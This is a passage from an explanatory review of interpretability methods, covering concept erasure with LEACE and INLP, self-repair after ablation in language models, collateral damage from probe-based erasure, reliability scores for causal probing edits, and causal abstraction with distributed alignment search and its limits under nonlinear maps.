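Deleting one head had left extent in the others, so Zhang and colleagues next used LEACE to erase extent from the whole output of the first block. They trained new probes for extent and redshift at every later stage. The last column of the table is a control in which they fitted the eraser to shuffled values of extent.

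| Stage | Extent, unedited | Extent, erased | Redshift, unedited | Redshift, erased | Redshift, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of block 1 (edited) | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| After block 2's attention | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
| End of the encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

Extent went from undecodable to almost fully decodable in a single attention step. A researcher who checked only the edited layer would have wrongly concluded that extent was erased from the later layers too.

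This looks like repair, but the model may not have had to recompute anything. AION-1 holds a separate activation for each of 585 pieces of input, called tokens, and Zhang and colleagues fitted both the eraser and the probes to the average over all of them. As they point out, the guarantee therefore does not cover individual tokens. Suppose one coordinate is z at one token and −z at another. The average is zero whatever z is, so a probe on the average finds nothing. An attention head that gives the first token a weight of 0.75 and the second 0.25 computes

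0.75z − 0.25z = 0.5z

and z is linearly decodable again. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know whether the encoder rebuilt the erased representation or formed a different one.

The redshift columns suggest that the restored version was not a full replacement. After block 2's attention, redshift was nearly as decodable as without the edit, with a gap of 0.006. Over the remaining blocks the gap grew to 0.054, against 0.011 for the control. Later blocks evidently extracted less about redshift from the edited activations than they normally would. Missing information about extent may not be the reason, since the erased direction could also have contained other clues to redshift. These figures also come from newly trained probes, so the original readout could have lost more or less.

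### Later layers that compensate for a missing component

Earlier studies that deleted whole components of language models, instead of properties, found another kind of compensation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. Each layer in such a model adds its output to a running total, and a final readout turns the total into a score for every possible next word.

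This allows two measures of a layer's importance. Its direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the predicted word, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how far the score falls when researchers replace the layer's output and let the later layers respond. McGrath and colleagues took the replacements from 15 other prompts. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, since removing a layer might also deprive later layers of something they need. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. The shortfall measures the compensation:

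compensation = direct effect − total effect

If a layer adds 3 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 1, the later layers have made up the other 2.

In one example, McGrath and colleagues removed the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more than usual. Other attention layers barely changed. Some of the later MLP layers, which process each position separately, normally lower the score of the predicted word, and after the ablation they lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues named the effect after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, but they admit in a footnote that the name slightly oversells it, because the score still falls on average. They had trained the model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout does not explain the compensation.

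McGrath and colleagues studied one model on one kind of prompt. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same behaviour in several model families and sizes when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text. Repair was incomplete, and its extent varied greatly from prompt to prompt, but sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect.

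Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms. The first is the final normalisation step, which divides the running total by its size. Suppose the deleted head contributed 2 to a word's score before normalisation, everything else contributed 6, and the size was 4. The score was then (6 + 2)/4 = 2. If the size stayed the same, deleting the head would lower the score to 6/4 = 1.5. But removing a component often shrinks the total. If the size drops to 3.5, the score is 6/3.5, or about 1.7, so rescaling alone has undone over 40% of the loss. The second mechanism, which they call "Anti-Erasure", involves small sets of neurons that normally counteract a head's contribution and do so less when the head is missing. It resembles the weaker MLP response in the Chinchilla model.

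These studies deleted components and measured word scores, so they don't show that a linearly erased property comes back. They do show that ablating a component can change the model's output only slightly even when that component contributes a lot on ordinary inputs. The total effect is still the right measure of whether the output depends on the component. To measure what the component normally contributes, a researcher has to hold the later layers' outputs at their original values so that those layers can't compensate. Repair also varies so much between prompts that an average over many of them can hide cases where the ablation did serious harm.

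## Why a model can be harmed without using the property: collateral damage

An ablation can also harm a model that never used the property. The deleted directions may contain other information the model needs, especially when the property is correlated with the model's task. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, traced this problem to the probe that chooses the directions.

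### Why a probe for one thing also uses another

The proof assumes conditions that favour the probe. The property has its own coordinates, separate from those the task needs, and a probe can classify every training example correctly from the property's coordinates alone. Adding the task coordinates therefore can't improve its training accuracy. The probe may still use them, because training can also favour a larger margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training activation. A support vector machine picks the boundary with the largest margin, and a logistic probe approaches the same boundary if it trains for long enough on data it can separate perfectly.

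Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with activations that have two coordinates, the first for profession and the second for gender. Suppose the training data are the six activations below, and a profession classifier predicts "nurse" whenever the first coordinate is positive. It classifies all six people correctly without using gender.

| Person | Activation (profession, gender) | After one round of INLP | Classifier's answer after INLP |
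|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | (2, 1) | (0.92, −0.62) | Nurse |
| Woman, nurse | (1, 3) | (−0.69, 0.46) | Surgeon (wrong) |
| Woman, surgeon | (−1, 3) | (−2.08, 1.38) | Surgeon |
| Man, nurse | (1, −3) | (2.08, −1.38) | Nurse |
| Man, surgeon | (−1, −3) | (0.69, −0.46) | Nurse (wrong) |
| Man, surgeon | (−2, −1) | (−0.92, 0.62) | Surgeon |

A probe that reads only the second coordinate separates women from men perfectly. Its margin is 1, set by the nurse at (2, 1) and the surgeon at (−2, −1). Now turn the probe's direction by a small angle φ towards profession. The distance of these two people from the boundary becomes

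cos φ + 2 sin φ

If sin φ is 0.1, the distance from the nurse at (2, 1) to the boundary is 0.995 + 0.2, or about 1.2. For small angles, the loss, 1 − cos φ, grows with the square of the angle, while the gain grows in proportion to the angle, so a small enough turn always increases the margin. The turn also moves the female surgeon at (−1, 3) closer to the boundary, but she starts farther away than the nurse. The margin peaks at 1.94, when the two are equally far from the boundary. The probe's weights are then proportional to (2, 3), so profession counts two thirds as much as gender.

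The general proof works the same way. It requires the task coordinates to separate the property's values only among the activations nearest the original boundary. The correlation can fail for other activations, as it does for the female surgeon and the male nurse.

### What the projection does to the classifier

INLP now deletes the direction (2, 3), and the table shows the results. The nurses at (1, 3) and (1, −3) differed only in gender before the edit. Their profession coordinates are now −0.69 and 2.08, and the unchanged classifier misclassifies the woman as a surgeon. Its accuracy has dropped from 100% to 67%. The classifier's answers depend on gender only because of the edit, but under amnesic probing, the drop in accuracy would count as evidence that the classifier used gender.

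A new probe can still classify the gender of four of the six people correctly, so INLP would continue. Because the activations have only two coordinates, the second round sets them all to (0, 0), and the classifier can only guess. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds cannot undo the mixing, because a projection has no inverse. They also prove that enough rounds can destroy everything in the activation.

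They conjecture that any method based on a probing classifier will fail similarly. LEACE needs no probe, and it does better in this example because all six people stay on the correct side of the classifier's threshold. But it also mixes the coordinates. The woman at (1, 3) has her profession coordinate reduced to 0.12, while the man at (1, −3) has his raised to 1.57. This happens because women here have a higher average profession coordinate than men, and an eraser that equalises the class means has to remove that difference too.

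Requiring a refitted probe to fall to chance can make the damage unavoidable. Suppose both labels are evenly split, and the task label matches the property in a share κ of cases. A linear classifier for the task is also a possible linear probe for the property. If it has the same accuracy a whether or not the two labels match, its answers agree with the property in a share

aκ + (1 − a)(1 − κ)

of cases. This is one half only if a or κ is one half. Uneven errors loosen the constraint, but the classifier's accuracy still can't exceed 1.5 − κ, which is 70% when κ is 0.8. An eraser that pushes every linear probe down to 50% accuracy must therefore harm a good linear classifier, whether or not that classifier uses the property. LEACE can avoid this because it guarantees something about the probe's loss, not its accuracy.

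### Classifiers built not to use the property

To see how much this matters in practice, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the property never varied.

| Dataset | Task | Property | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words, such as "never" | Sentences without negation |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Tweets by women |
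| Twitter-AAE | Is a tweet positive or negative? | Author's race, inferred from wording and location | Tweets labelled as by white authors |
| Synthetic-Text | Does a string contain a number word? | Length of the string | Strings of one length |

Ravichander and colleagues had trained networks in much the same way, and such training doesn't guarantee that a network ignores the property. There is some further evidence that the real-data classifiers here did ignore it. When the researchers probed them on examples where task and property were uncorrelated, a new linear probe predicted the property no better than chance.

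They then built datasets with values of κ from 0.5 (no correlation) upwards and ran about 20 rounds of INLP on each. The encoder (RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, for the real datasets) and the task classifier both stayed frozen. Since the classifier did not use the property, removing the property should have changed nothing.

On MultiNLI, accuracy fell to chance at every correlation level above 0.5. On the two Twitter datasets, it fell below 60%. On the synthetic text, it eventually reached 50% at every level, and did so faster when the correlation was stronger. Experiments with BERT as the encoder gave similar results. Fitting the eraser to balanced data therefore helps, but the synthetic-text results show that it doesn't make unlimited rounds of INLP safe.

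Before any deletion, the probes' accuracy rose with κ, although the activations contained little or nothing of the property itself. The probes were predicting the property from the task features, and INLP damaged the model by deleting those features. A refitted probe that scores above chance may therefore be using something correlated with the property.

Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In the synthetic text, researchers can change a string's length and measure how far the classifier's probability moves. With κ at 0.8, the probability moved about 25 points at the round where accuracy first dropped, more than it had before the erasure. As in the nurse example, the erasure had made the classifier depend on the property.

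The usual controls would not detect this collateral damage. Deleting random directions does little harm because they mostly don't overlap with the task features. Restoring the erased labels can also mislead, because with κ at 0.8 a new layer could score 80% from the property label alone.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing is flawed. Their experiments show that when the property and the task are correlated, a drop in performance after INLP is not enough to establish that the model uses the property. BERT's part-of-speech results are open to this objection, because a word usually determines its own part of speech. A narrower version applies to the agreement experiments. At the gap, the subject's number and the number of the correct verb are always the same, so a probe trained there cannot distinguish them. The large losses from layer 9 on may therefore come from erasing a verb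 form that BERT has already computed, though they would still show that BERT depends on what was deleted.

### Retraining the classifier after every projection

These experiments keep the classifier frozen, so they measure Δ, the harm to the unchanged model. In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues measure R by retraining the task classifier after every round of INLP while keeping the encoder frozen. On Synthetic-Text, MultiNLI and Twitter-AAE, accuracy fell less than before, but still by more than 20% when κ was above 0.8. With early stopping, the synthetic classifier was still sensitive to length, by about 10 points instead of 25.

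Retraining repairs the part of the loss caused by a mismatch between the old weights and the edited activations. In the nurse example, a retrained classifier can move its threshold from 0 to 0.8 and classify five people correctly instead of four. The rest of the loss comes from task information that the new classifier could not recover. Some of that information may still have been in the activations, because on the real datasets each new classifier trained for only one pass through the data.

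Neither version measures whether the classifier relies on the property, since the original classifier had not used it. As with the label control in amnesic probing, the retrained score is most useful when it stays low, because that means the edit has probably destroyed information needed for the task.

Retraining also hides differences between erasers. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proves that a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after any of several erasers, including LEACE and SAL, that collapse the same directions but differ in where they place what remains. In the two-coordinate example from the LEACE paper, mean projection leaves (h₁, 0) and LEACE leaves (h₁, h₁). A retrained classifier can recover h₁ equally well from either, but an unchanged model that adds the coordinates gets h₁ after mean projection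 and 2h₁ after LEACE. Unchanged language models can be very sensitive to such differences, which is probably why SAL did so much more damage than LEACE to the LLaMA models.

### Could use it, or already uses it

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) reply in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that critics had tested whether a model could be fine-tuned to use a property after its removal, whereas interpretability researchers want to know whether an existing model already uses it. The distinction is correct, and it is a good reason not to treat R as a measure of reliance. But it does not refute Kumar and colleagues' main result, which came from frozen classifiers, and it applies better to their appendix.

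Canby and colleagues also object that critics had tested only linear methods that delete a property. Researchers can instead set the property to a chosen value, and this may do less collateral damage. One such method is AlterRep, which Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, built from INLP. It finds the same directions w, each of length 1, but controls the activation's sign along them instead of deleting them:

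h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |w·h| w

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |w·h| w

Here h_N is what INLP would leave, and α is the strength of the edit. Every probe that INLP used now classifies h⁺ as positive and h⁻ as negative.

They used it to study relative clauses in BERT. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the gap is outside the clause "the officers love", so the verb should agree with "skater". If BERT uses the clause boundary, marking the gap as inside the clause should make "are" more likely. Edits at layers 5 to 8 had this effect, and at layer 7 they raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 points. The opposite edit lowered that probability by at most two points, from an average of only 8%. On sentences where BERT had originally given the wrong verb a higher probability than the right one, the opposite edit lowered the wrong verb's probability by up to 16 points.

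The hypothesis predicts which sentences the edit will affect, so this test guards against collateral damage better than a fall in average accuracy does. If both nouns are singular or both plural, the clause boundary shouldn't matter for the choice of verb, and the edits made no significant difference in those sentences. Edits along random directions did not produce the predicted pattern. The sentences used to find the directions were all in the past tense, where most English verbs don't show number, so the directions were unlikely to contain the answer to the agreement task. Probes could find the clause boundary at every layer, but only edits to the middle layers affected the verb as predicted.

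### Scoring edits with frozen probes

Canby and colleagues measured how accurately such edits target a property. They edited BERT's activation at the gap in sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The target was the number of the subject, "boy", and the property to preserve was the number of the noun just before the gap, "keys".

For each property, they trained a validation probe on separate sentences, sampled so that the two numbers were independent. This keeps a probe for one number from relying on the other, which was the fault in Kumar and colleagues' example. The validation probes were trained only on unedited activations and then frozen, not refitted.

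The scores use total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

completeness when setting a value = 1 − TV(probe's answer, certainty of the new value)

completeness when deleting = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] · TV(probe's answer, equal probabilities)

selectivity = 1 − TV(answer after, answer before) / m

Here k is the number of values the property can take. Selectivity uses the probe for the other property, and m is the largest change that this probe's starting answer allows. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either is low. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but little completeness, so its reliability is low.

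The table gives each method's scores at BERT's last layer, with the method set to the strength that made it most reliable. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack set a value by following the gradient of a nonlinear probe, with a limit on how far each coordinate may move.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Sets a value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Sets a value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
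| AutoAttack | Sets a value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Sets a value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Deletes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while the two deletion methods were the least reliable at nearly every layer. AlterRep used the same directions as INLP, so a better choice of directions cannot explain the difference between 1.00 and 0.33.

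### How a successful deletion can score as incomplete

For a two-way property, the completeness of a deletion is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the probability the frozen probe gives to "singular". This formula doesn't depend on whether the probe is right. If a linear probe σ(θ·h + b) has b = 1.6, deleting its direction θ makes it give "singular" a probability of 83% for every sentence. The probe's output then contains no information about number, but the deletion's completeness is only 0.34.

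The answers can also vary without being informative. If a frozen probe gives "singular" a probability of 95% for half the sentences and 5% for the other half, regardless of the subject's number, completeness is 0.10. A refitted probe would learn to ignore this variation. If the activations contained no information about number, it would give "singular" a probability of 70% for every sentence, because about 70% of the test subjects are singular. Even then, completeness would be only 0.60.

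Canby and colleagues acknowledge that a probe trained on edited activations should learn the overall share of singular subjects. They ask for equal probabilities because neither BERT nor the validation probe was trained on such activations. That is a sensible reason not to refit, but a frozen validation probe has different weights from BERT's later layers, so its output is only indirect evidence of how BERT will respond. A low completeness score also doesn't show that information about number survived, though some probably did, since the main validation probes were nonlinear and INLP and RLACE only target linear ones. With linear validation probes, both methods scored higher on completeness, though the ranking of methods stayed much the same.

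They explain this by saying that deletion has no matching natural input. Replacing "boy" with "boys" shows what activation BERT produces for a plural subject. But there is no corresponding noun without a number, so nobody can collect examples of what the activation should look like after a perfect deletion. Nouns like "sheep" come close, because "The sheep ___ the door" leaves the number open, but BERT might still favour one reading.

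Canby and colleagues also ran BERT's output layer on the edited activations. AlterRep reduced agreement accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero at most strengths, and more reliable edits generally had larger effects. The type of edit explains part of this pattern. If BERT uses number, perfectly reversing it should bring accuracy to about 0%, while perfectly deleting it should leave BERT guessing, at about 50%. Ranking edits by the size of the drop therefore favours methods that set a value over methods that delete it.

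### Newer models and an edit without a probe

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B, which is far larger than BERT, and to Pythia-70M, which is smaller. Their method, HDMI, needs no probe to choose its direction. It repeatedly moves the activation so as to raise the score of a target word and lower the score of the word the model would otherwise favour:

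h ← h + α ∇(score of "are" − score of "is")

At the last layer, where most of the experiments took place, the gradient is the difference between the two words' output weights. Raising the target word's score without also lowering the original word's reduced completeness on Llama from 0.94 to 0.74.

These are the results for number agreement:

| Method | Llama: completeness | Llama: selectivity | Llama: reliability | Pythia: completeness | Pythia: selectivity | Pythia: reliability |
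|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

AlterRep again changed its target thoroughly, but on Pythia it also greatly changed the other noun's number, so setting a value does not prevent collateral damage. HDMI did best on both models here and on most of the other grammatical tasks, but on one Llama task its reliability was 0.63 and FGSM's was 0.96. Khorasani and colleagues tested no deletion methods, so we don't yet know whether the low completeness Canby and colleagues found for deletion in BERT also holds in larger models.

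The selectivity scores cover only one other property per task, so they don't detect damage to anything else. On many of the other tasks, that property was the type of preposition near the gap, and selectivity was often a perfect 1.00. Some of these scores may mean little, because a prompt like "John walked because ___" has no preposition, which leaves almost no information about preposition type for ablation to damage.

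HDMI avoids the errors of a badly chosen probe, but it is poorly suited to testing whether a model relies on a property. At the last layer, adding the difference between the output weights of "are" and "is" favours "are" in any model with a linear output layer, even one that chose its verbs without using the subject's number. Khorasani and colleagues score the edits only with frozen validation probes, not with the model's output. This can show that a probe now classifies the edited activation as plural, but not that the model had used number to choose the verb.

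## Swapping a value instead of deleting it: causal abstraction

Setting a value inside a network is most informative when the researcher can predict exactly how the output should change. In causal abstraction, that prediction comes from a proposed algorithm for how the network does its task. The researcher changes one of the algorithm's intermediate values, makes the matching change inside the network, and compares the two outputs. If the outputs agree for every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

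*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might add x and y first, so the proposed algorithm computes an intermediate variable S = x + y and then outputs S + z. For the input (1, 2, 3), it outputs 6. If we replace S with its value for another input, (4, 5, 6), the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The input that receives the new value is called the base, and the input that supplies it is called the source.

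The matching change in the network is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on the source, copies the part of the activation that might hold S into the run on the base, and lets the unchanged later layers compute the output. Geiger and colleagues describe a network with the activation h = (x + y, x + y + z, z). It outputs h₂, which makes it a one-step network. With different output weights, the same activation gives a two-step network that outputs h₁ + h₃. Both networks add perfectly, and in both a probe can read x + y from h₁ without error.

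| Base (1, 2, 3), source (4, 5, 6) | Activation | Two-step network | One-step network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (3, 6, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| Swap h₁ | (9, 6, 3) | 12 | 6 |
| Delete h₁ | (0, 6, 3) | 3 | 6 |

The swap succeeds in the two-step network, which outputs 12 as the algorithm does, but fails in the one-step network. After the deletion, a refitted probe can still compute x + y as h₂ − h₃ in both networks.

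Real networks rarely match an algorithm on every pair of inputs, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = (pairs (b, s) for which N(b, L ← s) = A(b, S ← s)) / (all pairs (b, s))

N(b, L ← s) is the network's output on base b after we replace the contents of location L with those from the run on source s, and A(b, S ← s) is the algorithm's output after the same swap of S. If all three numbers are digits from 0 to 9, swapping h₁ gives an IIA of 100% in the two-step network and 6.7% in the one-step network. The 6.7% comes from base-source pairs with the same x + y, where the swap should change nothing.

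### Content and necessity

A successful swap is evidence about what later layers read from a location. If the two-step network had treated h₁ as x alone, its output would have been 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Deletion tests whether later layers can work without that content. The algorithm usually can't be used to predict the result, because none of its steps leaves S without a value.

The two tests can give different results. In Jiang's example, both coordinates of the activation (z, z) hold the same bit, and the task is to report that bit. The table compares deleting the first coordinate with swapping its value.

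| Model | Accuracy after deletion (%) | IIA, all pairs (%) | IIA, pairs with different z (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the first coordinate | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Reads the second coordinate | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Adds them, threshold 0.8 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Adds them, threshold 1.2 | 50 | 75 | 50 |

The two adding models have the same swap scores, although deletion made them look like opposites. With the lower threshold, changing one copy from 0 to 1 changes the answer, but changing it from 1 to 0 does not, because the other copy is enough. With the higher threshold, only the change from 1 to 0 affects the answer. An intermediate score can therefore mean that a location holds one of several copies that the model uses.

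Swapping both coordinates together gives all four models an IIA of 100%, so a perfect score for a large location does not show which part of it a model uses. It also does not show that the model would fail if the content were deleted, since later layers may compensate.

### Swapping whole activations in BERT

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to BERT after training it on artificial sentence pairs such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The task is natural language inference, which Ravichander and colleagues also used. An algorithm labels each pair by comparing matching phrases and combining the results step by step, so the same algorithm can serve as a hypothesis about how BERT computes its answers. BERT answered 88.5% of test pairs correctly, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM.

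For each intermediate variable, such as the relation between the two object phrases, the test went as follows:

1. Choose a layer and a position where the variable might be.
2. Take 1,000 examples that the model classifies correctly and swap the activation there for all million combinations of base and source.
3. Link two examples if the swaps between them succeed in both directions.
4. Find the largest group in which every example is linked to every other, and in which at least one swap should change the answer.

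Within such a group, the algorithm matches the network exactly. At least one swap must change the answer, because a network that didn't use the location would meet all the other requirements. BERT had sizeable groups for almost every variable, while the LSTM's groups were much smaller. For the object phrases, BERT's largest group came from layer 4, at the adjective in one of the two phrases.

Two features of the experiment weaken this evidence. The researchers chose the examples in the groups because the swaps worked on them, so we can't tell from them what BERT does on the rest. BERT's training data also included the correct relation for each pair of matching phrases, and the researchers then looked for those same relations. Without those extra labels, its test accuracy was only 54.5%.

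The comparison with probes is more convincing. Linear probes could decode the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location, even after correcting for selectivity, but swaps worked at only a few of those locations.

### Learning which directions to swap

Trying locations one at a time is slow, and copying whole coordinates fails when each coordinate mixes several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example in which the inputs p and q are 0 or 1 and the network should answer "true" only if both are 1:

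h₁ = p cos 20° − q sin 20°

h₂ = p sin 20° + q cos 20°

answer "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing p in the algorithm changes its answer to "true". Replacing h₁ in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false". But p can be read along the direction r = (cos 20°, sin 20°), because r·h = p. The researcher can swap only what lies along r:

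h′ = h_base − (r·h_base) r + (r·h_source) r

The first two terms ablate a single direction, and the last adds the source's value. The result is (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the network answers "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions. It rotates the activations of the base and the source, copies the rotated coordinates reserved for a variable from the source to the base, rotates the result back, and runs the unchanged later layers. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation R to reduce

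Σ loss(N(b, R, s), A(b, S ← s))

summed over pairs of inputs. Both the network and the algorithm stay fixed. Coordinates that the researcher has not reserved for any variable keep the base's values. The researcher has to choose how many coordinates each variable gets, though a later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this too.

A linear probe is trained to reduce

Σ loss(θ·h + b, z)

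where z is the property's label. The later layers do not appear in this formula, so a probe has no reason to prefer the directions they use. DAS does not train on the labels directly. It needs the variable's values only to work out what the algorithm would output after each swap, and the error signal reaches R through the later layers. A direction they ignore, such as h₁ in the one-step network, cannot reduce the loss however well it encodes x + y. This also separates DAS from AlterRep, which sets values along directions that probes have chosen.

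In Jiang's Parity networks, deleting the probe's direction did little harm because it was not close enough to u, the direction that the output head uses. A swap along u replaces the base's value of u·h with the source's, so it transfers the source's answer, apart from the effects of normalisation. Training through the head therefore favours directions that change u·h.

### What the search found

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that had learned to compare two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Three algorithms solve this task perfectly, so the network's accuracy doesn't show which one it uses. One records whether each pair matches, another records this only for the left pair, and the last stores the first object until the final step. The table gives IIA for a network with 16 numbers per layer, where guessing gives about 50%. The last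 column gives the best result from a search over groups of neurons.

| Stored in the algorithm | DAS, layer 1 (%) | DAS, layer 2 (%) | DAS, layer 3 (%) | Neurons, layer 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100 | 57 | 50 | 60 |
| Whether the left pair matches | 90 | 56 | 50 | 64 |
| The first object | 52 | 53 | 51 | 50 |

These are scores on the training pairs, from the best of three runs. Later work, such as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), scores alignments on held-out swaps.

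Directions can reach a perfect IIA without storing the proposed variable itself. In another experiment, BERT judged sentence pairs that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The proposed algorithm records whether one word implies the other and whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. At layer 9, DAS found 256 directions for each variable and reached an IIA of 100%. Geiger and colleagues then found that they could split the directions for word implication almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 97–98%. BERT had stored the two words there rather than whether one implies the other. The original swaps had worked because replacing both words also replaces the relation between them. The same check on the small network found no trace of the first object among the directions for "the left pair matches", with an IIA of 51%.

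### A map from any network to any algorithm

A rotation is a restricted kind of alignment map, and the definition of causal abstraction does not require the restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens without it. If the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it, with an IIA of 100%. The theorem has five assumptions:

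- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with a coordinate to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

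Most of these are plausible for modern networks. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second. They also found no two matching activations among 1,280,000 inputs to their small trained network. The third can fail for language models with very large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

The proof constructs the map by assigning a new code to every activation that an input can produce. Each coordinate of the code identifies the whole input by itself, which is possible because the inputs are countable and the real numbers are not. The coordinate reserved for S therefore contains x, y and z, which determine x + y. A swap between different inputs puts one input's code in that coordinate and another's in the rest. No unedited run produces such a mixture, so the map can turn it back into any unused activation that makes the later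 layers give the algorithm's answer. For the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), that answer is 12. There are always enough unused activations that give the right answer, because a small enough change to an activation leaves the answer the same.

The finished map is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, and they stress that the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

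Even a linear map can do some of the algorithm's work if it doesn't have to be a rotation. Recode the activation of the one-step network as

c = (h₂ − h₃, h₃, h₁ − h₂ + h₃)

which equals (x + y, z, 0) for every real input. Swapping c₁ turns (3, 3, 0) into (9, 3, 0). Converting back gives h = (9, 12, 3), and the network outputs 12. This works for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%, although swapping h₁ gave 6.7%. The map gets x + y by subtracting z from the total, and the conversion back adds the base's z again. The network itself never uses x + y as a separate step.

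No rotation can achieve this. A swap after a rotation adds P(h_source − h_base) to the base, where P is an orthogonal projection. For the output to change by exactly the difference in x + y, the second column of P must be (1 − t, t, −t) for some t. Because P is an orthogonal projection, the squared length of that column must equal its diagonal entry, t, so 3t² − 3t + 1 = 0, which has no real solution.

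### Matching networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues also tested how much of this happens with maps that researchers can train. They compared rotations with nonlinear maps built from reversible neural networks, and measured IIA on held-out swaps. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations again gave much lower scores at the third layer. With the nonlinear maps, the scores for the two matching algorithms were close to perfect at every layer, so they no longer seemed to show where the network stores its variables. In the best of five runs, the most complex maps reached an IIA above 80% even on a network with random weights.

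They found the same with language models. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Of the four sizes of Pythia they tested, only the two largest learn this task, yet a nonlinear map reached perfect IIA on untrained versions of all four. The largest, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, including before the first step.

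These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They are possible because an untrained network still passes on information about the names, and a suitable activation can make it give either answer, so the map only has to connect that information to the suitable activation. If the base and the source were the same sentence, the swap would change nothing and the network would answer as badly as before, but hardly any test pairs are like that.

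The clearest evidence comes from networks whose algorithm was known in advance. Sutter and colleagues used a task that two algorithms can solve:

(a and b) or (b and c)

b and (a or c)

Each letter stands for whether a particular pair of vectors is equal. One network was trained to store the two bracketed values of the upper formula in its second layer, and another to store b and (a or c). Rotations identified the right algorithm at that layer. For the network trained on the upper formula, IIA was perfect for its own algorithm and about 75% for the other. For the network trained on the lower formula, IIA was perfect for its own algorithm and about 65% for the other. With nonlinear maps, the difference in IIA between the two algorithms almost vanished in one network and vanished completely in the other. The comparison favours rotations, though, because the training put each variable in its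 own set of neurons, and networks trained without that constraint may not separate variables as neatly.

Nonlinear maps failed in one case, the algorithm that stores the first object, where IIA stayed near 50%. A map trained on 1,000 swaps scored over 99% on those same swaps, but with 1,280,000 training swaps it scored no more than 55% on its training set. The map that the theorem guarantees probably exists here but is too complicated for these reversible networks to represent.

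### The argument about powerful probes returns

Hewitt and Liang's large probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones. A large alignment map can likewise match an algorithm to an untrained network almost as well as to a trained one. Sutter and colleagues draw this parallel and note that researchers never agreed on how to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

When measuring IIA with a learned map, the later layers keep their original weights, as they do when measuring Δ. But the researcher also searches for the map with the highest score, just as D is the accuracy of the best probe. The score therefore depends on both the network and the family of maps, so an obvious control is to train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network.

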